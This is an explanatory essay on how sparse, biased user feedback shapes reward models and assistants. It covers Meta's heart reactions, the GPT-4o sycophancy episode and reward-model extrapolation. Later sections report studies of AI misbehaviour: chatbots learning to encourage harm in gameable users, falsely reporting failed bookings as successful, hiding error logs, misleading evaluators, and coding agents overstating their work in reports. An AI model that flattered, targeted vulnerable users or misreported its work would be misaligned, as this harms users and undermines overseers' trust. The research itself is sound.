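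Asta's thumbs ratings were so sparse and self-selected that its analysts measured success by clicks on links instead. Users click links on at least 15% of the reports from Asta's paper-finding tool, and those who do are more likely to come back than those who give a thumbs-up. But clicks are also biased, because readers have no reason to follow a link if they find everything in the summary, and good reason to if they distrust it. The click rate on reports from Asta's question-answering tool was 5.5% for those a language model had judged to be high quality and 3.8% for those it had judged to be low quality, so clicks are only loosely related to quality.

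Developers also have to decide what silence means. Meta labelled every message with a heart as 1 and every message without one as 0. Its reward model therefore learned to predict

chance of a heart = chance that the user loves the message × chance that a user who loves it leaves a heart

Suppose users love a chatbot's farewells and tax answers equally often, 60% of the time, but leave hearts on 0.5% of the farewells they love and 0.05% of the tax answers they love. The reward model would score farewells ten times higher, at 0.3% compared with 0.03%.

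Han and colleagues found that Meta's hearts were concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. When Meta trained the assistant with the larger weight on hearts, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The assistant also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished.

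In a live test with a million prompts per version, the rate of heart reactions rose by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Users may have liked the assistant's more cheerful tone. But an assistant can also get more hearts by bringing conversations to the point where people usually give them, which raises the second factor in the formula without raising the first.

Users also rarely gave hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, and Meta relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

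Button design limits what users can express. On Meta AI, users leave a heart with a long press, but they can't use it to express disappointment. They can do that with a thumbs-down, but not explain why. Both buttons appear beside the answer, so users tend to rate it before they have acted on it. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone may follow an assistant's guidance, regret it later and never return to the conversation to say so. They also found that potentially distorting conversations with Claude received more thumbs-up than the baseline. Most users may enjoy such conversations at the time, or the ones who do may be especially likely to click.

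*Feedback by Design* (2026) tested FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface with aids meant to lower four barriers to giving feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024) argues instead for discussions between companies and various publics about what language models should be used for. A user who thinks a landlord's help desk shouldn't use a chatbot at all can't express that by rating its answers.

### Feedback inside ordinary conversation

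People also react in words, with "thanks", "that's wrong" or a rephrased question. Developers can search stored conversations for these reactions without asking users to do anything. Much of the research uses two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. WildChat comes from a service that offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for the conversation logs.

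*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) used a language model to search the LMSYS conversations for praise, corrections, repeated questions and requests for clarification. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 check WildChat conversations against a list of signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. The table shows both results alongside those from Nam and colleagues' tone classifier.

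| Method | Material | Share with feedback | Negative signals per positive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) | LMSYS conversations with a follow-up | 34% of conversations | about 15 |
| Shi and colleagues | WildChat conversations with a follow-up | 12.8% of conversations | about 3 |
| Nam and colleagues | Google coding assistant | 8% of turns | about 7 |

All three methods recover far more feedback than buttons do, but the results depend heavily on what counts as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and found feedback in the second user message of 30 of them. Shi and colleagues found feedback in about one in eight conversations from the same collection. Liu, Zhang and Choi count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because it implies that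 the first answer fell short, though a stricter reader would call it the next step in the task.

Automatic extraction also makes mistakes. On a sample that a person had labelled, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method found 58 of the 101 pieces of feedback and flagged 76 passages that the person hadn't marked. Many of those were debatable, but a developer who trains on such data is relying partly on how the extractor classifies feedback.

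A written complaint can carry much more information than a thumbs-down because it may explain what went wrong. Whether that helps in training is disputed. Liu, Zhang and Choi had a stronger model use users' complaints to rewrite poor answers. Training on the rewrites helped on short questions that people had written for a benchmark, but not on longer and more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers evaluate such rewrites. In their tests on real complaints, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. When only the rewrite made with the complaint had fixed the problem, a language model asked to pick the better rewrite chose it in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the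 small one.

The test on real complaints counted a problem as fixed if the rewrite addressed the complaint, which favours the model that had read the complaint. The automatic scoring also agreed only weakly with human annotators. The evidence is stronger for errors that the researchers planted, where the scoring agreed well with people. Feedback on these errors raised the small model's success rate from 43% to 78% and the large model's from 86% to 96%. So complaints can contain information that a model would otherwise lack, although a model wrote the complaints in this part of the study.

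But many complaints are personal. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan hasn't found a fault in the first recipe. The researchers used a model to sort the complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as reasons to change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. Training a general assistant on the rest would impose individual users' needs on everyone else.

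Extracted feedback also leaves out many users. About two-thirds of the million LMSYS conversations contained a single question and answer, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues had no follow-up to search. Satisfied users often leave once they have what they need, which is why positive feedback makes up only 1.25% of user messages, according to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. Frustrated users leave too. Nam and colleagues found that programmers who stopped using Google's assistant had been somewhat more negative in tone while using it than those who continued. A developer who keeps collecting feedback from the remaining users will gradually hear less from frustrated users.

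Language filters also exclude some users' feedback. In the 2024 study, the annotator excluded conversations that were not in English or were offensive, which left 223 of 300. The 2026 study used only English conversations so that annotators could read them. This is sensible for a small research group, but a developer who did the same would learn nothing from feedback in other languages.

Praise is especially hard to interpret because it can follow either a good answer or a successful jailbreak, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones in both LMSYS and WildChat. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests that it might have refused. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise also had the lowest average quality, and many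 came from users who were attempting a jailbreak and used praise as encouragement. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were pleased to get good answers to difficult requests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how feedback from volunteers can influence both a model's training and the decision to release it. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

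A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how a useful signal can do damage. Suppose training maximises

total reward = main reward + w × thumbs reward

and suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 0.3 points on the main reward, while the flattering answer wins by 1 point on thumbs. Training will favour candour as long as w is below 0.3 and flattery once it is above. The main reward still prefers candour, but it no longer decides the outcome. OpenAI believes that something like this happened, with several changes together weakening the primary signal that had held sycophancy in check.

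OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable evaluation and A/B test results, and it launched the model.

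The A/B test was not an independent check on the thumbs signal. Its measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so if the people who click tend to reward agreement, they would do so in the test as well as in the training data. Two such measures can match closely. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the average score from the reward model trained on hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. Han and colleagues present this as evidence that the reward model is a good guide to user satisfaction. The correlation is good evidence that the model predicts hearts, but neither measure would reflect the disappointment of a user who leaves no reaction.

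The episode is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't show how sycophantic the model would have become with the thumbs signal alone, or without it.

The episode also does not show that the users who clicked were unrepresentative. People may enjoy flattery in the moment. If so, a random sample of users would have favoured the update too, even if everyone in it had answered, and correcting for who clicks would not have helped. The error would be treating a moment's approval as a measure of whether the answer served the user well. OpenAI could have distinguished these explanations by asking a random sample of users for ratings, comparing these with the volunteers' ratings,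 and asking the same sample again a few weeks later.

User feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI released the update over two days, Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

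Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, which would allow expert testers' doubts to outweigh the test results. It also proposed an optional early testing phase for users interested in giving feedback, who would again be volunteers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could reduce the reward for flattery that users later regret, but only if OpenAI can also learn what happened to the people who stopped using ChatGPT.

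## What a model learns where feedback is thin

People who stop using an assistant, or who never click, supply no comparisons. The reward model still scores the answers given to people like them, based on what other people preferred.

### How a reward model fills a gap

A reward model can't look up a stored score for each answer, because almost every combination of prompt and answer is new. Instead, a language model converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers called features, often thousands of them, and the reward model adds them up with a weight on each. In its simplest form, which Liu and colleagues use in their survey of the standard pipeline, the score is

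r(x, y) = η₁ φ₁(x, y) + η₂ φ₂(x, y) + …

where each φ is a feature and each η is its weight. Real features rarely correspond to a single idea, but it helps to imagine that one measures brevity, another politeness and another whether the topic is law.

All questions share these weights. If raters keep choosing the shorter of two answers about cooking, fitting raises the weight on brevity, and short answers about tenancy law score higher too. Reward models need this kind of extrapolation because nobody can collect comparisons on every question. If correct answers in Welsh and English have similar features, the model will learn something about Welsh answers from English comparisons. Extrapolation becomes a problem when a subgroup with few records has different preferences.

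In the earlier example, most users prefer short answers 70% of the time, but people asking about tenancy law prefer them only 20% of the time, because they need to know the exceptions. To predict the 70%, the model must score short answers ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than longer ones. To predict the 20%, it also needs a weight, d, of about −2.2 that applies only to short answers about tenancy law.

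Training usually keeps weights near zero unless the data support larger ones, so that the model doesn't learn an exception from every coincidence. Suppose that other users' comparisons fix the short answer's general lead at 0.85 in log-odds, and that fitting subtracts 2.5 × d² from the total log-likelihood, where d is the tenants' difference from that lead. With no tenancy comparisons, the model predicts that 70% of tenants prefer the short answer. If the short answer wins one in five tenancy comparisons, the prediction falls to 61% after five comparisons, 46% after 20 and 22% after 500. A stronger or weaker penalty would change these figures, but the model would still assume that tenants share everyone else's preferences until it had comparisons from tenants themselves.

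### Hidden context

The model can only learn that exception if something in the prompt shows that the question is about tenancy. Often the prompt doesn't reveal what divides people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the person's income, the instructions a rater was following or the day of the week. When the context is hidden, the model must give each answer one score for everybody, however many comparisons the developer collects.

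Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, standard fitting produces scores that rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Borda count is also a voting rule, and like a vote, it reflects which answer each person prefers but not how much is at stake for them.

Suppose users ask a health assistant whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. One in ten takes blood thinners, which raise the risk of bleeding from ibuprofen, but doesn't say so in the prompt. The table gives made-up values for three possible answers.

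| Answer | Value to most users (90%) | Value to users on blood thinners (10%) | Average value | Average chance of winning a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | −100 | −1 | 90% |
| Yes, unless you take blood thinners | 8 | 10 | 8.2 | 55% |
| Ask a pharmacist | 2 | 5 | 2.3 | 5% |

The reward model ranks the plain "yes" first, although that answer has the lowest average value and endangers one user in ten. Every user in this example correctly judges which answers are better for them, and the users on blood thinners supply comparisons in proportion to their numbers.

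Under-recording can cause the same problem for larger groups. With these values, the answer that mentions blood thinners comes first once the people who take them supply more than a third of the comparisons. At a heart clinic where they make up 40% of users, they would supply enough if all users had the same observation rate. If their rate is a quarter of everyone else's, they supply only 14% of the comparisons, and the plain "yes" comes first again.

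Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same point with a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but deprives the rest of information they need to afford college.

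Averaging over hidden context is sometimes harmless. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's opinions vary around each answer's average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. Random differences in mood or attention may come close to meeting these conditions. The ranking goes wrong when particular answers divide people, as the plain "yes" does. It's also not obvious that a developer should always give strong preferences more weight, since a small group with extreme views could then decide what everyone gets. In any case, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone.

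A reward model can at least learn where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They checked how often each model scored a jailbroken answer above a safe one. A standard reward model did so 52.4% of the time when trained on the helpfulness half, 3.7% when trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% when trained on both. Scoring each answer by a very low point in its predicted spread cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

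This is a useful safeguard when both sides of a disagreement are well recorded, as they were here. It offers much less protection to a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons, and none to a group that supplies no comparisons, because the model learns the spread from recorded disagreement.

### Qualities that rise and fall together

Records can also be thin for combinations of qualities. Full answers are rarely brief, for example, so raters seldom see one that is both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that overlap can't hold for exact texts, because nearly every text is unique. They show that overlap among the features that determine people's preferences is enough, meaning that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the records. This result requires that the model can identify the features and that no unrecorded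 trait of the users affects both what they see and what they prefer.

The researchers tested what happens when some combinations become rare, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three-quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to pick the winner of each comparison. They trained the reward models on the texts and the winners but not the scores. They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. In the first, an answer's lead in truthfulness was unrelated to its lead in following instructions, and in the other three the correlation rose to 0.9.

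Each model was then tested on two sets of comparisons. One set contained new comparisons with the same correlation as the model's training set. The other contained only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar cases | Accuracy on cases that break the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
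| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing on the cases that break the correlation. A developer who tested it on familiar cases would have seen a drop of less than two points. The row for 0.6 is the closest to ordinary practice, because the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

The loss follows from how little most of the comparisons teach. When one answer is better on both qualities, it wins however the model weights them, so the comparison doesn't help to find the weights. Only pairs that set one quality against the other do that. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

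1/2 − arcsin(ρ) / π

which is 50% at a correlation of 0 and 14% at 0.9. Out of 15,000 comparisons, the useful ones would fall from 7,500 to about 2,150.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that a model with unlimited data could still learn the right weights, because no combination was completely absent. Their reward models were small and built on fixed features from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and a larger model trained end to end might lose more or less accuracy.

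### Users who choose their own questions

When people write their own prompts, they influence which answers they judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialist topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. The resulting data show a preference for jargon on specialist questions, but not what a worried patient would think of the same answers. Expertise is a confounder here because it affects both what people see and what they prefer. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* describes a similar problem with outcomes that companies log in the course of business, such as whether a message led to a sale. Training directly on these outcomes can teach a model spurious correlations.

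Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF to measure the effect of confounding. In the original dataset, the raters' aims fully determined which prompts they saw. Raters judging helpfulness saw mostly requests for assistance, while raters judging harmlessness saw prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing cases, such as how a rater focused on helpfulness would judge answers to a harmful prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed the original and synthetic labels to vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's aim, from 50%, where the two were unrelated, to 100%. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons.

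They compared three designs that each took the rater's aim as an input. The basic model added the aim to the features of the text. The two-headed model computed one shared set of features and passed it to a separate scoring network for each aim.

The adversarial model was a two-headed model with an added network, the opponent, trained to predict the rater's aim from the shared features. Training rewarded the shared part for predicting preferences and penalised it when the opponent's predictions were accurate. This pushed the model to discard features that revealed only the type of prompt and keep those that helped predict preferences.

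| Prompts that matched the rater's aim in training | Basic model | Two-headed model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases. When 90% of training prompts matched, the adversarial model was three points more accurate than the basic one. When all of them matched, every model fell below 55% and the adversarial model did slightly worse than the others. The training set then had no examples of either group judging the other's prompts, and a better design couldn't make up for that.

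Accuracy on matched cases instead rose, from 60.9% to 64.1% for the basic model and from 66.3% to 68.4% for the adversarial one, as the share of matched prompts went from 50% to 100%. A developer who tested on the same kind of data as the training set would conclude that the reward model was improving.

Some of the synthetic labels may be wrong, which would lower every figure in the table. But the labels were of the same kind at every level of matching, so errors in them don't easily explain the decline. A bigger obstacle to using the adversarial model is that training it requires information about each user's aim, which companies usually don't have.

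### When preferences carry over

These results are also the best evidence that preferences can transfer between groups. When 80% of prompts matched, the training set had 6,000 mismatched comparisons instead of 15,000, yet the adversarial model lost only 2.4 points. It also beat the basic model trained on all 15,000. The two groups were following different and sometimes conflicting instructions, so ordinary user groups with more in common might need even fewer comparisons of their own.

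A reward model trained on sparse feedback can also predict how users react to new models. Meta's reward model predicted heart reactions across ten versions of its assistant. None of those versions had been optimised for hearts, so the match didn't depend on training them to score well on the reward model. But the tests compared assistants, not groups of users, so they are weak evidence about transfer between groups.

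When Han and colleagues trained assistants on the reward model's scores, the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, the uses most associated with hearts in the training data.

Transfer can also fail completely. In experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a reward model trained only on harmlessness judged helpfulness correctly 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Transfer depended on whether the two sets of judgements relied on the same features, which a developer can't determine from one group's comparisons alone.

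### How optimisation enlarges an error

An error in the reward model may look small until a developer trains an assistant on it. For the usual training objective, Liu and colleagues give the best possible solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp( r(x, y) / τ )

where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

In the tenant example, suppose the assistant starts out writing short and long answers equally often. Without tenancy comparisons, the reward model scores short answers 0.85 points higher than long ones. If τ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(8.5), or roughly 4,800, so the assistant gives tenants a short answer 99.98% of the time. But the reward model predicted that only 70% of tenants would prefer a short answer, and 80% actually prefer a long one.

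With five tenancy comparisons, the assistant would still write short answers 98.8% of the time. With 20, it would do so only about 15% of the time, because the long answer would now have a slight lead. A few records from a subgroup with little feedback can therefore reverse what the assistant does there, while the same number of extra comparisons about cooking would change almost nothing.

Optimisation also favours answers that the reward model overrates, so the assistant can appear to the developer to have improved most where it has improved least. Suppose the developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 drafts whose true quality has a standard deviation of one point, the reward model's errors are random, and everything is normally distributed. Where records are plentiful and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the winning draft would score about 2.6 points above average and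 be about 2.5 points better. Where records are thin and the errors have a standard deviation of two points, the winner would score about 5.6 points above average but be only about 1.1 points better.

Random errors eliminate much of the potential gain, but the chosen draft is still better than average. Systematic errors, such as wrongly assuming that tenants like brevity, can make the answers worse than they were before training.

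Training can itself create regions with little feedback. As Liu and colleagues explain, it shifts the assistant towards answers that were rare or absent when raters made their comparisons, so good accuracy on the original data doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. One defence is to lower the score wherever the reward model is uncertain, but this helps only if measured uncertainty is high where records are missing. It could be low there if, for example, several reward models trained on the same cooking questions all confidently predicted that tenants like short answers.

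### Learning to target a small group

A group that gives little feedback can still change how a model treats that group, as an early simulation study showed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, directly on users' ratings, without a separate reward model. The chatbot already had safety training, and other language models played the users.

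In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence and rated its reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

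When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot became harmful within a few rounds of training. One trained version told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling medicine from her workplace was a clever plan.

The researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rated such answers poorly. Notes about each user's background hinted at which group the user belonged to. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

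A 2% share of gameable users was enough, while five comparisons did little for the tenants, because the chatbot gathered new feedback in every round and the evidence accumulated. The way the researchers chose examples may also have contributed. Only 6.25% of conversations became positive examples, so gameable users could have supplied up to 32% of them if they gave the highest ratings.

The background notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which may have made the task too easy. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both types of user, Williams and colleagues replaced this clue with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When both types began with identical descriptions and messages, and only their later replies differed, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations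 with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Weaker clues therefore didn't prevent the harm, and they spread some of it to users who had never rewarded it.

Standard benchmarks mostly failed to detect the change. Scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language often barely moved, even when every user in training was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. This makes sense if the harmful behaviour depends on clues that the benchmark questions don't contain.

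Adding safety data to the training didn't solve the problem either. The researchers mixed in comparisons from HH-RLHF and another safety dataset, making up as much as 75% of the training data, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour. It did improve the benchmark scores, which therefore overstated how much safer the chatbot had become.

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better in some settings. In a booking task, though, the chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. After filtering, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

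One objection is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails, and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Their main reply is that the result requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. They add that repeatedly deploying such a chatbot to real people would be costly and ethically problematic, and they cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators.

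This is good evidence that targeting can happen, but little evidence of how likely it is in a commercial assistant. There, fewer than 2% of users may reward harmful answers, and those users may rarely give feedback and may give the model fewer clues. The researchers found similar harm in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

Later studies of real users support parts of the argument. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations, and a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. They also found that potentially distorting conversations received more thumbs-up than the baseline, which suggests that some users reward them.

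Not every harmed user would eventually complain. Some people who sent messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it, but most of those who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed still held those beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On synthetic prompts, it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. They did not train an assistant on the feedback to see whether it would learn to target vulnerable people.

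Meta trained assistants on real users' reactions, but Han and colleagues broke down the results by type of use, not by how vulnerable users were. Each version answered at least a million prompts, so a group that wrote 2% of them would have supplied at least 20,000. That would have been enough to examine separately if Meta had known which users were in the group.

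## Behaviours that raters see poorly

Even if Meta had known which users were vulnerable and had collected a reaction from each one, it would have missed any fault those users couldn't see. People notice at once whether an answer is polite, brief or neatly laid out, but they are much worse at noticing a step that failed in the background, a subtle error, or harm that comes weeks later. The tenant who typed "thanks, that helps" had no way of knowing that the rule came from another country.

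When a user rates an answer they can't judge properly, the developer gets a value for the outcome, Y, but it is the value the user believed to be correct. This is a different problem from missing ratings, where the developer gets no value.

### Judging from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what standard training learns from a rater who sees only part of what happened. Let s be everything that happened during a task, G(s) its true value and o the part the rater sees. The rater forms a belief about which events could lie behind o and judges by their average value:

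G_obs(s) = average of G(s′) over the events s′ that the rater thinks could lie behind o

The rater then chooses between two cases by the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs in place of the true values. If the same events always look the same to the rater, unlimited comparisons determine G_obs up to a constant. Training therefore favours the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs, whereas the developer wanted the policy with the highest J, the average of G.

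The rater can err in either direction. The overestimation error E⁺ is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the underestimation error E⁻ is G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: average E⁺ is higher, and so is J_obs. The agent looks better partly because the rater overrates it more.
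- *Overjustification*: average E⁻ is lower, and so is J. The rater underrates the agent less, but the agent does worse work.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

Their main theorem compares a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs with one that is best by J_obs but not by J. Relative to the first, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because J_obs equals J plus average E⁺ minus average E⁻. The second policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so it must have a higher average E⁺ (deceptive inflation), a lower average E⁻ (overjustification) or both.

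In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success with CUDA adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts one more point. The rater reads only the log. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped there.

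Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a rater who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. The rater then values the short log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is higher than the −4 for a visible failure. The table also includes a second case, in which CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time and the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the short log hides a failure.

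| Policy after installing the driver | True value, first case | Value to the rater | True value, second case | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the policy that hides errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation. In the second, the agent should stop, but a suspicious rater would judge stopping very harshly, so training selects a visible attempt that will probably fail, which is an example of overjustification.

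With these values, hiding errors looks better than showing them whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/6, or about 83%. The simulated booking assistant exploited a similar weakness in the ratings when it told users that their failed bookings had succeeded.

The distortion depends largely on the assumption that the rater doesn't know the agent's policy. A rater who knew exactly how often the agent hid failures, and reasoned perfectly, would be right on average. To know this, real raters would have to keep track of an agent that changes throughout training.

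A developer could instead model what the rater believes and account for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had failed. It produced the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the first case above because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The developer therefore can't tell from the rater's comparisons what the rater thinks of suppressing errors, and a reward function that strongly favours it still fits those comparisons perfectly.

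### Wrong answers that look right

An early experiment with real people seemed to show training exploiting this kind of weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write tests and run it. Each group judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which.

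For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a task-specific reward model and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
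|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, but the share that were correct barely rose. Less effort doesn't explain this, since the students evaluating programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's. Its wrong programs could pass every test the students wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

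The study is much weaker evidence about ordinary training than these figures suggest. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the stories. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead.

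Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. They tested only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the human study. They also found truncated problems in the programming task, though only in about a third of cases.

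The human results still apply to the models Wen and colleagues tested. A reward model that has no access to the story is an extreme case of Lang's rater, so the experiment illustrates what can happen when the judge lacks the evidence. It doesn't show how often a competent developer would create that situation. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

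### Agents that report on their own work

Coding agents have put many developers in the position of Lang's rater. A developer hands over a task, leaves, and returns to a summary that the agent wrote. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with logs from 5,851 real sessions, which averaged about 61 actions each. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. This isn't a fault in itself, since summaries are meant to leave things out. But the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so developers couldn't treat a thin summary as a warning sign.

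Summaries also contain false claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 37% of a random sample of 435 reports from the same collection of sessions contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Such a report is convincing because the tests were genuine.

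The random sample matters because complaints can't show how common the problem is. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions but counts a failure only when the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. Its counts would therefore leave out any false report that the developer believed.

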